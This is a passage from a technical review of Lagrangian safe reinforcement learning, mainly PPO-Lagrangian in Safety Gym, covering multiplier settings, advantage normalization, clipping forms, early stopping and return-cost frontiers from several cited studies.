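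This arithmetic is consistent with a 2017 experiment by Achiam and colleagues, in which PDO earned a lower return when its multiplier started at 1,000 instead of 0. The experiment changed only the starting value, but 0 and 1,000 are too far apart to show much about the choice that users of current libraries face, between, say, 0.001 and 1.

The later studies do not fill that gap. Zhang and colleagues write that performance may depend heavily on both the multiplier's starting value and its learning rate, but their sensitivity study varies only the learning rate, and the multiplier in their Lagrangian baseline starts at 0. Stooke and colleagues keep the starting value at 0 even in the experiments where they recommend a different one.

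There is some reason to expect the starting value of λ to have only a small effect on the final policy. Stooke and colleagues note that λ would not stay at the correct value even if it started there, because each epoch only partly optimizes the policy. In the two-variable model, the starting value's influence on an oscillating run fades at the rate a/2, so with a = 0.02 about 4% of it remains after 333 epochs. However, the model leaves out an important possibility: a robot that has learned to stand still under a heavy penalty may collect too little experience of reward to recover when the penalty falls, in which case the starting value would affect the final policy. This is most likely for a robot like Doggo, which has to learn to walk before it can earn much reward.

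### Reward scale and balanced gradients

The correct multiplier grows in proportion to the rewards, so the reward scale determines whether a multiplier of 1 is high or low. If all rewards are scaled by ρ, the multiplier's starting value and all three PID gains must also be scaled by ρ to keep the course of training the same.

Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25. They multiplied the rewards by a factor ρ of 0.1, 1 or 10 and kept the controller at K_I = 0.001 and K_P = 0.1. Learning differed greatly across the three runs. With rewards ten times larger, training went as if the gains had been ten times smaller, and λ had still not reached its final value by the end. With integral control alone, they also scaled K_I in proportion to ρ, and the learning dynamics were the same for K_I = 0.1 with ρ = 10, K_I = 0.01 with ρ = 1, and K_I = 0.001 with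 ρ = 0.1.

A learning rate that works in one environment can therefore be relied on in another only if the rewards are of similar size. With λ starting at 0 and K_I fixed, a tenfold increase in reward makes the minimum cumulative violation ten times as large, even though the robot and hazards are the same. The balance between reward and cost can also shift during a run as the robot gets better at its task, which makes a fixed K_I too low or too high.

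As a remedy, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient. With u = λ/(1 + λ) as the weight on cost, the policy follows

(1 − u)∇J_R − uβ∇J_C, where β = ‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖.

The factor β gives the reward and cost gradients the same length, so at λ = 1 they have equal weight in the policy update, whatever the units of reward and cost. If rewards grow tenfold, β also grows tenfold, and λ can stay the same.

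With balanced gradients, the correct multiplier should also be close to 1 when the limit binds. At the best policy, the reward and cost gradients then point in the same direction, and the ordinary method needs a multiplier λ* with ∇J_R = λ*∇J_C. The ratio of the gradients' lengths, β, therefore equals λ*, so β∇J_C = ∇J_R. The balanced gradient becomes (1 − 2u)∇J_R, which is zero only at u = 1/2, that is, at λ = 1. If the limit does not bind, the correct multiplier is still 0.

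Balancing made the learning curves nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales. Stooke and colleagues got similar results with integral control alone and on DoggoGoal2. They also tried setting β to the ratio of how far a reward-only update and a cost-only update would each move the policy's action probabilities. This worked too, but the curves were less uniform than with gradient lengths.

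Balancing makes λ = 1 an obvious starting value, where earlier theory had offered little guidance. But Stooke and colleagues started from 0 in these experiments, so the recommendation rests on the method's design rather than a test. Starting at 1 could cause trouble at the very beginning of training, when a robot that hardly moves may touch nothing and its estimated cost gradient is mostly noise. Balancing scales this noise up to the length of the reward gradient, and at λ = 1 it would get half the weight from the first epoch on. Their implementation smooths β with a moving average, which limits sudden jumps but does not make the gradient estimate more accurate.

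Balancing removes the dependence on the scale of the reward, which is the part that Stooke and colleagues tested, but it leaves the cost limit in its original units. The controller still responds to J_C − d, so K_I = 0.001 has a different effect when the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode than when it is an amount of energy.

### Slower multipliers in other experiments

Zhang and colleagues used TD3, an off-policy algorithm, which trains repeatedly on stored experience. Their Lagrangian baseline updates a single multiplier, λ, from stored batches and constrains the average predicted future cost to a value close to zero. They varied the multiplier's learning rate for this baseline on a task with a speed limit. They did the same on a driving task for feasible actor-critic, a method that trains a network to give every state its own multiplier. Both methods were sensitive to the rate, but feasible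 actor-critic was more sensitive.

The main comparison used a multiplier learning rate of 0.00001, a thirtieth of the policy's. This did not make the ordinary Lagrangian method reliable. On the speed-limit task with a four-legged robot, its trained policies broke the limit in about 27% of steps (95% confidence interval ±14 percentage points, five seeds). The cost rate over the whole of training was only 8%, so the final policies were less safe than the average policy during training. The slow multiplier was evidently enough on a cart-pole task, where the final cost rate was 0.03%.

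These results support the claim that the learning rate matters, but they help little in choosing one for PPO-Lagrangian. The ratio of 1 to 30 compares step sizes for quantities with different units. It also comes from an algorithm that updates λ from small stored batches, whereas PPO-Lagrangian updates it once per epoch from whole episodes. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a competing method with a fixed penalty, and the sensitivity of learned multipliers was an argument for it.

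*Safety First*, a student project by Bradie, Haas and colleagues at Carleton College, comes closer to the usual setting. They trained OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian on the level 2 Goal task with the Car robot for 10,000 epochs of 1,024 steps. With the default multiplier learning rate of 0.035 and a cost limit of 25, the robot earned almost no reward and still exceeded the limit. With a lower learning rate, cost and return were high at first and then fell, but the final policy had a higher return and a cost closer to the limit than with the default.

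Bradie and colleagues then tested multiplier learning rates of 0.035, 0.0035 and 0.00035 over several seeds, with a cost limit of 100. The two slower rates earned more return than the default while still holding cost to 100, and the slowest did best. They conclude that the policy benefits from learning the task before the constraint takes effect. That strategy is reasonable for a simulated robot, but for one that trains in the real world it means accepting the early violations that the constraint is supposed to prevent. Final return and final cost do not count those violations.

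The default rate also changed λ faster in these runs than it would with longer epochs. With 1,024 steps per epoch, λ gets about 20 times as many updates per million steps as with the 20,000-step epochs that the students tried later. To change λ as fast per step with the longer epochs, the three rates would have to be about 0.68, 0.068 and 0.0068. The equivalents of the two rates that worked fall on either side of the default 0.035, so the result does not show that the default is too fast with longer epochs. Each short epoch also added only about one complete episode to the cost estimate, which makes a fast multiplier even noisier.

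Bradie and colleagues later considered the short epochs a mistake. When they used 500 epochs of 20,000 steps, with the limit at 100, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose from under 5 to about 10. They attribute the gain to better policy updates. But if the multiplier's learning rate stayed the same, the longer epochs also made λ change about twenty times more slowly per environment step, so either or both could explain the gain. TRPO without a constraint also improved with longer epochs on another task, which suggests that better policy updates account for part of it.

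The returns are also not directly comparable with those on the original Safety Gym, because the Carleton students used the newer Car from *Safety-Gymnasium*. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had adjusted the physical parameters of its Point and Car robots to stop them from shaking excessively.

### Several constraints at once

With more than one constraint, each has its own multiplier, and gains that suit one constraint may not suit several. Constraints on collisions, speed and energy, for example, may all penalize much the same behavior, so their multipliers can rise together. In the extreme case, where the same constraint is entered three times, every violation raises three multipliers and their combined weight grows three times as fast. In the two-variable model, K = 0.01 then acts like K = 0.03.

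Conflicting constraints cause a different problem. Suppose a robot must stay above one speed and below another, and it breaks each limit in a different part of the episode. Both multipliers rise, but their effects on average speed largely cancel. If the code divides the combined objective by one plus the sum of the multipliers, two multipliers of 5 leave reward with a weight of 1/11. The robot then gets little guidance on the task and may still break both limits.

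*LOCU* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) tested Lagrangian methods on Circle tasks, in which a simulated ball, car or drone earns reward for following a circular path, with one limit on leaving a boundary region and another on high speed. Its PPO-Lagrangian baseline used PID multipliers with K_P = 0.15, K_I = 0.005 and K_D = 0.1. The proportional gain is three times the default in FSRL, the library the baseline is built on, and the integral gain is ten times the default. Over five seeds, training was unstable and the robots did not follow the circle reliably, so Lim and Yoo left PPO-Lagrangian out of their remaining experiments.

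Lim and Yoo kept TRPO-Lagrangian, which used similar PID multipliers with K_P = 0.2 and K_I = 0.002. PID multipliers alone therefore do not explain PPO-Lagrangian's failure. PPO's policy updates or its higher integral gain may have contributed. In harder task versions with a minimum speed and near-duplicate constraints, Lim and Yoo observed that Lagrangian methods could keep a higher return but satisfied the constraints less consistently when fast-growing multipliers destabilized training.

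Like that of Zhang and colleagues, this evidence comes from researchers proposing a rival method, and a baseline's failure at one set of gains is weak evidence about how well it could perform at others. Lim and Yoo also state that performance becomes more sensitive to the multipliers' starting values as the number of constraints grows. The plain update makes this likely, because each multiplier that starts too high can fall only as fast as its own constraint's limit allows.

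## Cost-advantage estimation, normalization and clipping in the policy update

The multiplier λ weights the cost advantage in the policy update, and implementations compute, scale and clip that advantage differently. Two runs with the same λ in every epoch can therefore change the policy by different amounts, and can move the probabilities of some actions in opposite directions.

### One critic or two

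With a constant λ and exact predictions, a single critic trained on reward minus λ times cost would give the same advantages as separate reward and cost critics, because GAE is linear in the rewards. Once λ changes, the single critic is out of date, so the advantage estimate weights an action's immediate cost by the new λ and its predicted future cost by the old one.

When the controller changes λ quickly, a single critic for the penalized reward can make a large error. With FSRL's default PID gains, a steady excess of 35 gives λ = 5.27 at the first update and 1.79 at the second. If an action incurs an immediate cost of 1 and raises expected future cost by 9, the correct penalty at the second update is 1.79 × 10 = 17.9. A single critic that had fully learned the first multiplier would instead give a penalty of 1.79 × 1 + 5.27 × 9, or about 49 (with the GAE parameter κ at 0). FSRL avoids this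 error by training one critic network for reward and another for each cost.

Stooke and colleagues use separate reward and cost critics that share parameters with the policy, so training the cost critic also changes the features that the policy uses. FSRL keeps the networks apart but trains them with one optimizer. Its optional limit on gradient size, which is off by default, applies to their combined gradient. If costs suddenly jump, the cost critic makes large errors and its gradient dominates the total, so the limit shrinks the policy's gradient too.

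### How far ahead a cost advantage looks

The advantages discount distant costs, but the limit applies to undiscounted cost. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the weight of a cost that arrives 400 steps after an action from 0.018 to 0.135. OmniSafe has a separate discount factor for cost, so a user can lengthen the horizon for cost alone, while FSRL uses one factor for both reward and cost. A longer horizon brings the cost gradient closer to the quantity that the limit constrains, but the critic then has to predict further ahead, which tends to increase its errors and the noise in the estimate.

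The GAE parameter κ sets how much the estimate of future cost relies on recorded costs and how much on the critic's predictions. If the critic is accurate, a cost l steps after an action has weight γ^l. A share κ^l of that weight comes from the recorded cost, and the rest comes from predictions made in between. SafePO uses κ = 0.95 for both reward and cost, and Stooke and colleagues used 0.97.

| Steps between action and cost | Observed share, κ = 0.95 | Observed share, κ = 0.97 |
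|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 74% |
| 50 | 8% | 22% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5% |

At κ = 0.95, the critic supplies 92% of the signal for a hazard that the robot reaches 50 steps after a wrong turn. If the critic has not learned to predict cost on the approach to a hazard, the turn gets almost no penalty, and only the last few steps before contact get a clear one. A higher κ reduces this dependence on the critic but is not necessarily safer, as CPO showed in 2017 when it overestimated cost gradients at κ = 1.

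If PPO-Lagrangian's cost critic is so poor that the cost advantages are mostly noise, the policy does not learn to avoid contact, measured cost stays above the limit, and λ keeps rising. With rescaling, the rising λ shifts weight from reward to noise, and the robot may lose its skill at the task while still breaking the limit. Lowering the multiplier's learning rate would only delay this failure, even though the multiplier appears to be rising too fast.

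### Bias in the critic and bias in the multiplier

The policy gradient depends only on differences between actions, but the multiplier update depends on the level of cost, so a critic can be accurate enough for the gradient and useless for the multiplier. If the critic predicts a discounted cost that is too low by b in every state, each cost advantage is too high by b(1 − γ)/(1 − γκ), or about 0.17b at γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95. This constant shift has no effect on the unclipped gradient on average. But if λ were updated from the critic's prediction instead of measured cost, the same error would move the policy away from the limit.

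A policy that spreads 25 unsafe steps evenly over a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99, so a multiplier λ updated from the critic's predictions would stop rising when the predicted cost falls to 2.5. If those predictions are 1 too low, λ stops rising when the true discounted cost is 3.5, which corresponds to 35 unsafe steps per episode, 10 more than intended.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) trained Safety Gym robots from camera images with a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. They first set λ from the cost critic's average prediction over stored states, as earlier work had done, but the critic's bias prevented the robots from learning safe policies. Published techniques for reducing such bias did not solve the problem. They then updated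 λ from the undiscounted cost of each training episode, which they found stable and effective as long as the multiplier's learning rate was low enough.

They report this finding only in text, without learning curves for the version that failed, so readers can't tell how large the bias was or how far cost exceeded the limit. They attribute the bias to the robots' restricted view, the stored experience and the way they trained the critic. PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym uses fresh data and distance sensors, so its bias may well be smaller. Its usual implementations also avoid the problem, because OmniSafe, FSRL and Stooke and colleagues all update the multiplier from measured cost. The finding is a reason to keep that design, especially for anyone who wants to smooth a noisy λ by updating it from the critic's predictions.

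Measured cost did not make the method of Hogewind and colleagues insensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. With the Doggo robot on the level 1 Goal task, cost ended slightly above the limit of 25. Tripling the rate from 0.000002 to 0.000006 made the policy markedly safer and lowered its return. (Their table of settings gives the default as 0.0002, a hundred times the value in the text.)

### Centring and standardizing

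PPO implementations commonly normalize advantages before the policy update, either by centring them (subtracting the batch mean) or by standardizing them (also dividing by the standard deviation). The choice is fairly harmless with a single advantage, but with separate reward and cost advantages it can change the balance between reward and cost.

Centring the cost advantages has little effect on the unclipped gradient, because adding a constant to every advantage does not change the gradient on average. It can matter once clipping begins, because PPO clips according to the sign of an advantage. If two actions have cost advantages of 3 and 1, the cost term discourages both. After centring, the advantages are 1 and −1, and the cost term favours the second action.

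Dividing by the standard deviation is a larger intervention. Write σ_r and σ_c for the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages. Leaving out the means, the combined score becomes

A_r/σ_r − λA_c/σ_c = (1/σ_r) × (A_r − λ(σ_r/σ_c)A_c).

The factor in front changes only the overall size. Inside the bracket, the policy update behaves as if the multiplier were λσ_r/σ_c. By default, FSRL standardizes both advantages separately in each minibatch (the part of the batch used for one gradient step). OmniSafe has a switch for each advantage, so there are four possible combinations. If standardizing means dividing by the standard deviation, a logged multiplier of λ = 1 with σ_r = 0.5 has the following effective values.

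| Advantages divided by their standard deviation | Effective λ at σ_c = 2 | Effective λ at σ_c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Reward only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cost only | 0.5 | 5 |
| Both | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Standardizing both advantages can reverse the update for an action. In the first section's worked epoch, the short cut had A_r = 1 and A_c = 1.5. At λ = 0.85 its combined advantage was −0.15, so training made it less likely. If both advantages are standardized, with σ_r = 0.5 and σ_c = 2, the combined advantage becomes (2 − 0.85 × 0.75)/1.85, or about +0.74, and training makes the short cut more likely at the same λ.

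λ can eventually make up the difference, since it keeps rising as long as cost is over the limit, but normalization changes how much violation this takes. Suppose the policy needs an effective multiplier of 2. Without standardizing, λ has to reach 2, which takes a cumulative violation of at least 200 under the plain update with η = 0.01 and a starting value of 0. With both advantages standardized and σ_c = 2, λ has to reach 8, which takes at least 800. With σ_c = 0.2, it has to reach only 0.8, which takes at least 80. A learning rate tuned with one kind of normalization is therefore a poor guide to the right rate with another.

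The effective multiplier also changes within a run, and it can fall when costs rise. Suppose λ is 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, so the effective value is 1. The robot then learns to drive faster, contacts become frequent, and σ_c rises to 2, which lowers the effective value to 0.25. A measured excess of 35 raises λ to 1.35 at η = 0.01, but the effective value only reaches 0.34. Restoring it to 1 requires λ = 4, which takes a net excess of 300. Without standardization, the larger cost advantages would have strengthened the cost gradient before λ changed.

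Standardizing does have the benefit of making the balance between reward and cost independent of the units of reward. If all rewards grow tenfold, σ_r does too, and the standardized advantages don't change. Stooke and colleagues achieved the same independence by matching the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. They suggested that running normalization of rewards and costs might have a similar effect but did not test it. Their matching factor is a moving average with a coefficient of 0.9, whereas a standard deviation recomputed for each minibatch can jump from one gradient step to the next.

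Rare costs make those jumps severe. If one action in a minibatch of 64 has a positive cost advantage x and the others have 0, the standard deviation is about x/8, and standardizing gives that action a score of about 7.9 regardless of x. A cost advantage of 0.1 therefore gets the same penalty as one of 10. In a minibatch with no real danger, standardizing scales small errors in the critic's predictions up to the typical size of real differences in reward. The effect disappears when λ is zero, but near the limit λ is usually positive and contacts are rare.

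A compromise is to standardize the reward advantages but only centre the cost advantages. The effective multiplier is then λσ_r, so a given λ sets the same trade-off when the reward is rescaled, and serious dangers still count for more than slight ones. The weight on cost still drifts as σ_r changes during learning, but it no longer falls when contacts become frequent.

Some libraries can also normalize the raw signals before they reach any critic. SafePO's developers favour normalized observations but found that normalizing rewards did not always help, and clearly did not in the velocity tasks with the Hopper and Walker2d robots. FSRL's developers warn in a code comment that their reward normalization can lower final performance. Neither group gives a result for costs. If a program does normalize costs, the multiplier update still needs the raw values, because a limit such as 25 unsafe steps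 is set in raw units.

### Three ways to clip

There are three natural ways to apply PPO's clipping when the update uses both a reward advantage and a cost advantage. In each, p is the probability ratio, clip(p) is that ratio limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2, and the objective is divided by 1 + λ.

- Combined clipping merges the advantages into A = (A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ) and maximizes min(pA, clip(p)A).
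- Reward-only clipping maximizes [min(pA_r, clip(p)A_r) − λpA_c]/(1 + λ), so nothing restrains the cost term.
- Separate clipping maximizes [min(pA_r, clip(p)A_r) − λ max(pA_c, clip(p)A_c)]/(1 + λ). The maximum appears because the policy should lower cost, so the pessimistic choice is the higher one.

OmniSafe uses combined clipping. Its PPO-Lagrangian class inherits from the PPO class and changes only how the advantage is calculated, so PPO's ordinary clipping applies to the merged advantage. A comment in the same file shows a policy loss without clipping or division by 1 + λ, which does not match the inherited method. SafePO's documentation also describes merging the two advantages before the policy loss, which suggests combined clipping there. FSRL clips only the reward term. Stooke and colleagues describe separate clipping, with a clipped objective for cost analogous to the one for reward.

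At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio is 1 and the three objectives have the same gradient. They differ only after repeated steps have pushed ratios outside the clipping range. For example, with λ = 1, an action that helps the task but is dangerous might have A_r = 1 and A_c = 2. Its combined advantage is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, so the policy should choose it less often. In this example, earlier steps have already lowered its ratio to 0.7.

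Under combined clipping, the two candidates are 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35 and 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.4. The minimum, −0.4, does not depend on p, so the action no longer affects the gradient. Under reward-only clipping, the reward term is the minimum of 0.7 and 0.8, so its slope stays at 1. The cost term has a slope of −2, so the total slope after rescaling is −0.5 and the probability keeps falling. Under separate clipping, the reward slope is still 1, but the cost term is the maximum of 1.4 and 1.6, which is the clipped value and has a slope of 0. The total slope after rescaling is therefore +0.5, which pushes the probability of a dangerous action back up.

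| Derivative with respect to p | p = 0.7 | p = 1.0 | p = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined clipping | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward-only clipping | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Separate clipping | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Under separate clipping, the positive derivative raises the ratio only until it passes 0.8, where the cost term becomes active again and the total derivative returns to −0.5. The ratio therefore stays near 0.8, roughly where combined clipping would have stopped pushing it down. Separate clipping keeps the ratio from falling much further within one batch, even as a side effect of changes to other actions. If the ratio instead starts at 1.3, separate clipping lowers it twice as fast as combined clipping does.

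Separate and combined clipping differ only when an action helps the task but raises cost, or hurts the task but lowers cost. Such actions are common in Safety Gym.

Reward-only clipping differs from the other two forms even when reward and cost agree. For an action with A_r = 1 and A_c = −2, its derivative at a ratio of 1.3 is +1, while the other two give 0. The unclipped cost term can therefore keep changing the policy as the batch becomes less representative of it. The difference grows with the multiplier. For the dangerous action at p = 0.7 and λ = 9, the derivatives are 0 for combined clipping, −1.7 for reward-only clipping and +0.1 for separate clipping.

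FSRL leaves the cost term unclipped and also standardizes cost advantages within each minibatch. After the first update in the earlier example, with λ = 5.27, the cost term's weight on the probability ratio of the one dangerous action among 64 is about 7.9 × 5.27/6.27, or 6.6. For an action with a reward advantage one standard deviation above average, the reward term's weight is 0.16. Such strong corrections may reduce cost quickly at the start of training, but they may also make the robot overcautious based on a few samples.

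How often clipping matters depends on how far the policy moves within an epoch. Stooke and colleagues took eight gradient steps per batch, each on the whole batch, and used a clipping band of 0.9 to 1.1 for the probability ratio. With SafePO's minibatches of 64, a single pass over 20,000 recorded steps takes 313 gradient steps. SafePO's band is wider, but the ratio can leave it at many more steps.

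### When early stopping interrupts a correction

Clipping does not bound how far the policy moves, so many implementations also stop an update once the KL divergence from the old policy exceeds a threshold. In FSRL the threshold is 0.03, which is 1.5 times the target of 0.02. After each pass over the batch, FSRL averages the estimated divergence of all minibatches and skips the remaining passes if the average exceeds the threshold, so the first pass always finishes. Because FSRL measures the divergence on each minibatch before its gradient step, the policy can end well beyond the threshold.

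This rule can stop the update whether or not the changes make the robot safer. When λ rises sharply after a violation, the cost term moves the policy quickly, and the update may stop after one pass even though the policy still exceeds the cost limit. Changes that increase reward also raise the average divergence, so learning to drive faster in open space can end the update before it has corrected the robot's behaviour near hazards.

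For a normal distribution over one action with a fixed standard deviation s, shifting the mean by m produces a divergence of m²/(2s²), so the early-stopping threshold of 0.03 allows a shift of 0.245s. FSRL starts with s at about 0.61, which makes the shift about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. If a robot has to change its average steering from 0.6 to −0.3 in every state, and each update stops exactly at the threshold, it needs about six epochs. If only 5% of the recorded states need the change and the policy stays the same in the others, the average divergence for the same shift is a twentieth as large, so the threshold allows a shift of about 0.66 and two epochs are enough. Early stopping therefore interferes most with corrections that change behaviour everywhere, such as slowing down, and less with local ones, such as swerving around one obstacle.

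At η = 0.01, a cost excess of 35 lasting six epochs adds 2.1 to the multiplier λ, even if the policy is already moving in the right direction. Engineers call this integral windup, where a controller's output keeps growing although the system is already responding as fast as it can. When cost reaches the limit, λ is too high, and the robot becomes more cautious than it needs to be. FSRL's integral gain of 0.0005 would add only about 0.1 over the same period, so its default controller is much less prone to windup.

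Stopping the policy update early can also leave the cost critic undertrained. FSRL trains the policy and critics on one combined loss in the same loop, so stopping the policy update also ends the critics' training on that batch. The cost critic therefore gets the fewest passes in epochs when the policy changes a lot, which is when it has much to relearn. Stopping only the policy update and letting the critics finish would avoid this.

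Early stopping is still useful when only the reward term is clipped, because it is then the main limit on the cost term's effect. Without it, a large λ could ruin a policy in one epoch. Stooke and colleagues list no divergence threshold among their settings, but they clipped both terms and used the narrower clipping range. The early stopping in OpenAI's 2019 code may have slowed some safety corrections in that comparison. Checking this would require knowing how many passes each update completed and whether the interrupted updates cluster in epochs when cost was over the limit.

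### Experiments on these details

Researchers have studied PPO's implementation details closely in unconstrained problems. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that details outside the core algorithm accounted for most of PPO's reward gain over TRPO. In *What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) varied more than 50 choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated control tasks. The documentation of CleanRL, a reinforcement learning library, lists advantage normalization, a clipped critic loss and clipping of the overall gradient norm among the details of a standard PPO implementation.

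These studies are good evidence that small details can decide a comparison between algorithms, but their findings on normalization do not apply to PPO-Lagrangian. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing advantages in each minibatch made little difference. This is expected with a single advantage, because dividing it by σ_r multiplies the whole policy gradient by one number, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels such a factor. With two advantages, the division changes the ratio between reward and cost, which Adam cannot restore. The three clipping forms are the same without a cost term, so an unconstrained experiment cannot compare them either.

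The closest experiment in constrained problems is Stooke and colleagues' test of reward scales. It shows that the relative size of the reward and cost gradients matters a great deal, so standardizing advantages probably does too. But they balanced gradients rather than advantages, and they used one GAE parameter, one discount factor and one clipping form throughout. Hogewind and colleagues' results concern the multiplier's input, and the SafePO developers' results concern observations and rewards. FSRL's developers write that they carefully studied key hyperparameters and believe implementation and tuning are both crucial, but their README reports no runs that separate the two.

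None of these groups reports an ablation of the clipping form, cost-advantage standardization or early stopping in PPO-Lagrangian. The effects of these three choices on violations, as described here, follow from the equations and the code, and their size in Safety Gym is unknown. Measuring it would require runs that share the same library, multiplier rule and seeds. Standardization also changes the effective multiplier, which would confound a comparison at a fixed multiplier learning rate. A fair test would therefore sweep that rate separately under each normalization and compare the best results.

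## Fixed multipliers and the choice of cost limit

A single run at a single cost limit cannot show whether PPO-Lagrangian gives up more return than safety requires. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied this in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* by fixing the multiplier λ and recording the resulting return and cost. The first version appeared in October 2025, and a much larger revision in March 2026 included 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

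Spoor and colleagues trained policies on eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, using ten seeds for each multiplier. Four of the tasks put the Point robot in the level 1 versions of Circle, Goal, Button and Push. In the other four, a simulated hopper, two-legged walker, half cheetah or ant runs forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. The researchers then set two cost limits per task, 25 and 10 for the Point robot and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks. At each limit, they compared the best fixed multiplier with OmniSafe's two automatic multiplier updates, gradient and PID.

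### How the sweep traces a frontier

Each fixed multiplier produces one pair of numbers, the average return and the average cost over the last 5% of training. At λ = 0.1, cost has 9% of the weight in the policy update, so the robot gets a high return but commits many violations. At λ = 10, cost has 91% of the weight. Plotting return against cost for all 25 multipliers gives an estimate of the return-cost frontier, the highest return available at each level of cost.

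The slope of the frontier at a given cost limit shows how restrictive that limit is. Suppose that loosening a limit from 10 to 15 raises the best return from 6 to 12, and loosening it from 40 to 45 raises it from 24 to 24.5. The slope is 1.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so each additional unsafe step adds twelve times as much return under the stricter limit. In the ordinary Lagrangian method, the slope also equals the multiplier λ, because otherwise a small move along the frontier would increase J_R − λJ_C, which the policy already maximizes.

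The frontiers in the study have different shapes. In Circle, the slope is steep below a cost of about 20 and shallow above it. In Button, it is roughly constant. The hopper's frontier is steep below 25, flatter from 25 to 300, and steep again above 300.

The second steep stretch of the hopper's curve cannot come from the best possible policies. Mixing two policies gives a return and a cost on the straight line between theirs (the argument behind the zero duality gap), so the true frontier can never become steeper as cost rises. Either PPO fell short in the middle range or smoothing distorted the curve. An empirical frontier therefore describes what one algorithm achieved with one set of settings. In a preliminary test on Circle with five seeds, soft actor-critic produced a different frontier from PPO's, and PPO had the better trade-off.

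Slopes are also hard to compare between tasks because they depend on the scales of return and cost. Multiplying all rewards by ten would make any frontier ten times steeper without changing what the robot can do. Spoor and colleagues found steeper slopes on the speed tasks than on the Point tasks and concluded that the speed tasks are more restrictive, although they traced the difference to these scales. They added that a steep slope does not make a task harder to learn. Within a task, the slope is a useful guide to choosing limits.

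### The multiplier that meets the limit

Spoor and colleagues estimated the best fixed multiplier, λ*, by smoothing the curve of cost against λ and taking the point where the smoothed curve crosses the cost limit. The second limit in this table is 10 for the four Point tasks and 400 for the speed tasks.

| Task | λ* at a limit of 25 | λ* at the second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 1.07 |
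| Goal | 2.31 | 4.67 |
| Button | 4.33 | 7.95 |
| Push | 0.73 | 2.24 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 0.61 |

The range of λ*, from 0.07 to 7.95, is surprising because the revised study balanced the lengths of the reward and cost gradients, which should bring the correct multiplier close to 1 wherever the limit binds. Sampling noise is a likely reason. It adds to the measured length of both gradients, so balancing equalizes the lengths of two noisy estimates rather than those of the true gradients.

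The frontiers are still valid with gradient balancing, since every point on them is a return and a cost that trained policies reached. But the λ* values apply only to code that balances gradients in the same way. The hopper's λ* of 0.07 is doubtful even for such code, because it lies below the smallest multiplier in the sweep.

### Fixed and updated multipliers at the same limit

Spoor and colleagues define the best method as the one with the highest return among those whose average cost is within the limit. On the Goal task with a limit of 10, the gradient update had a return of 6.62 and a cost of 9.06. The PID update had a return of 22.34, but its cost was 27.47, nearly three times the limit. When the limit was 25, all three methods exceeded it, some narrowly, so none counts as the best.

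On the speed tasks, the best method changes from row to row. Each cell gives the average return, then the average cost with its standard deviation.

| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292; 6.3 ± 6.3 | 1,683; 24.5 ± 6.2 | 1,444; 26.6 ± 15.7 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 ± 3.8 | 3,128; 22.6 ± 5.6 | 3,132; 29.8 ± 12.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862; 4.8 ± 3.0 | 2,746; 22.3 ± 15.1 | 2,965; 16.8 ± 28.3 |
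| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 ± 1.0 | 3,387; 27.8 ± 5.0 | 3,332; 18.6 ± 7.6 |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980; 429 ± 199 | 1,683; 358 ± 35 | 1,713; 347 ± 45 |
| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334; 410 ± 319 | 3,400; 382 ± 59 | 4,089; 418 ± 25 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089; 284 ± 428 | 2,940; 315 ± 191 | 3,366; 387 ± 62 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023; 506 ± 296 | 2,727; 323 ± 163 | 2,204; 377 ± 132 |

By the study's rule, the gradient update is best in four of these eight settings, the PID update in three and the fixed multiplier in one.

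The fixed multiplier does not hold cost near the limit. At a limit of 25, its average cost on the speed tasks was between 0.5 and 6.3, so it left most of the permitted cost unused. At a limit of 400, its average cost was above the limit on three of the four tasks, and the standard deviation was between 199 and 428. Both automatic updates had a smaller standard deviation on every task at that limit.

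One would expect this if λ* does not determine which policy is learned. In the earlier example, the fast and cautious policies score the same at λ*, so some seeds could settle on one and some on the other. Besides removing the need to search for λ*, an automatic update raises λ when a seed's policy becomes too fast and lowers it when the policy becomes too cautious, which pulls both kinds of seed towards the cost limit.

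A looser limit did not reliably increase return. When the limit rose from 25 to 400 under the gradient update, the hopper's average return stayed at 1,683 and the ant's fell from 3,387 to 2,727. Every policy that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one, so training under the looser limit must have missed better policies that it could find under the stricter one. *OmniPiano* (2026) describes a similar result with other algorithms. On a simulated piano-playing task with a limit on motor power, the CUP method played least accurately under the loosest of four limits.

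### Violations smaller than the spread between seeds

Seven of the 24 average costs in the table exceed their limit, each by less than its standard deviation, which Spoor and colleagues treat as variation between seeds. For example, the hopper's PID runs exceeded the limit of 25 by 1.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 15.7.

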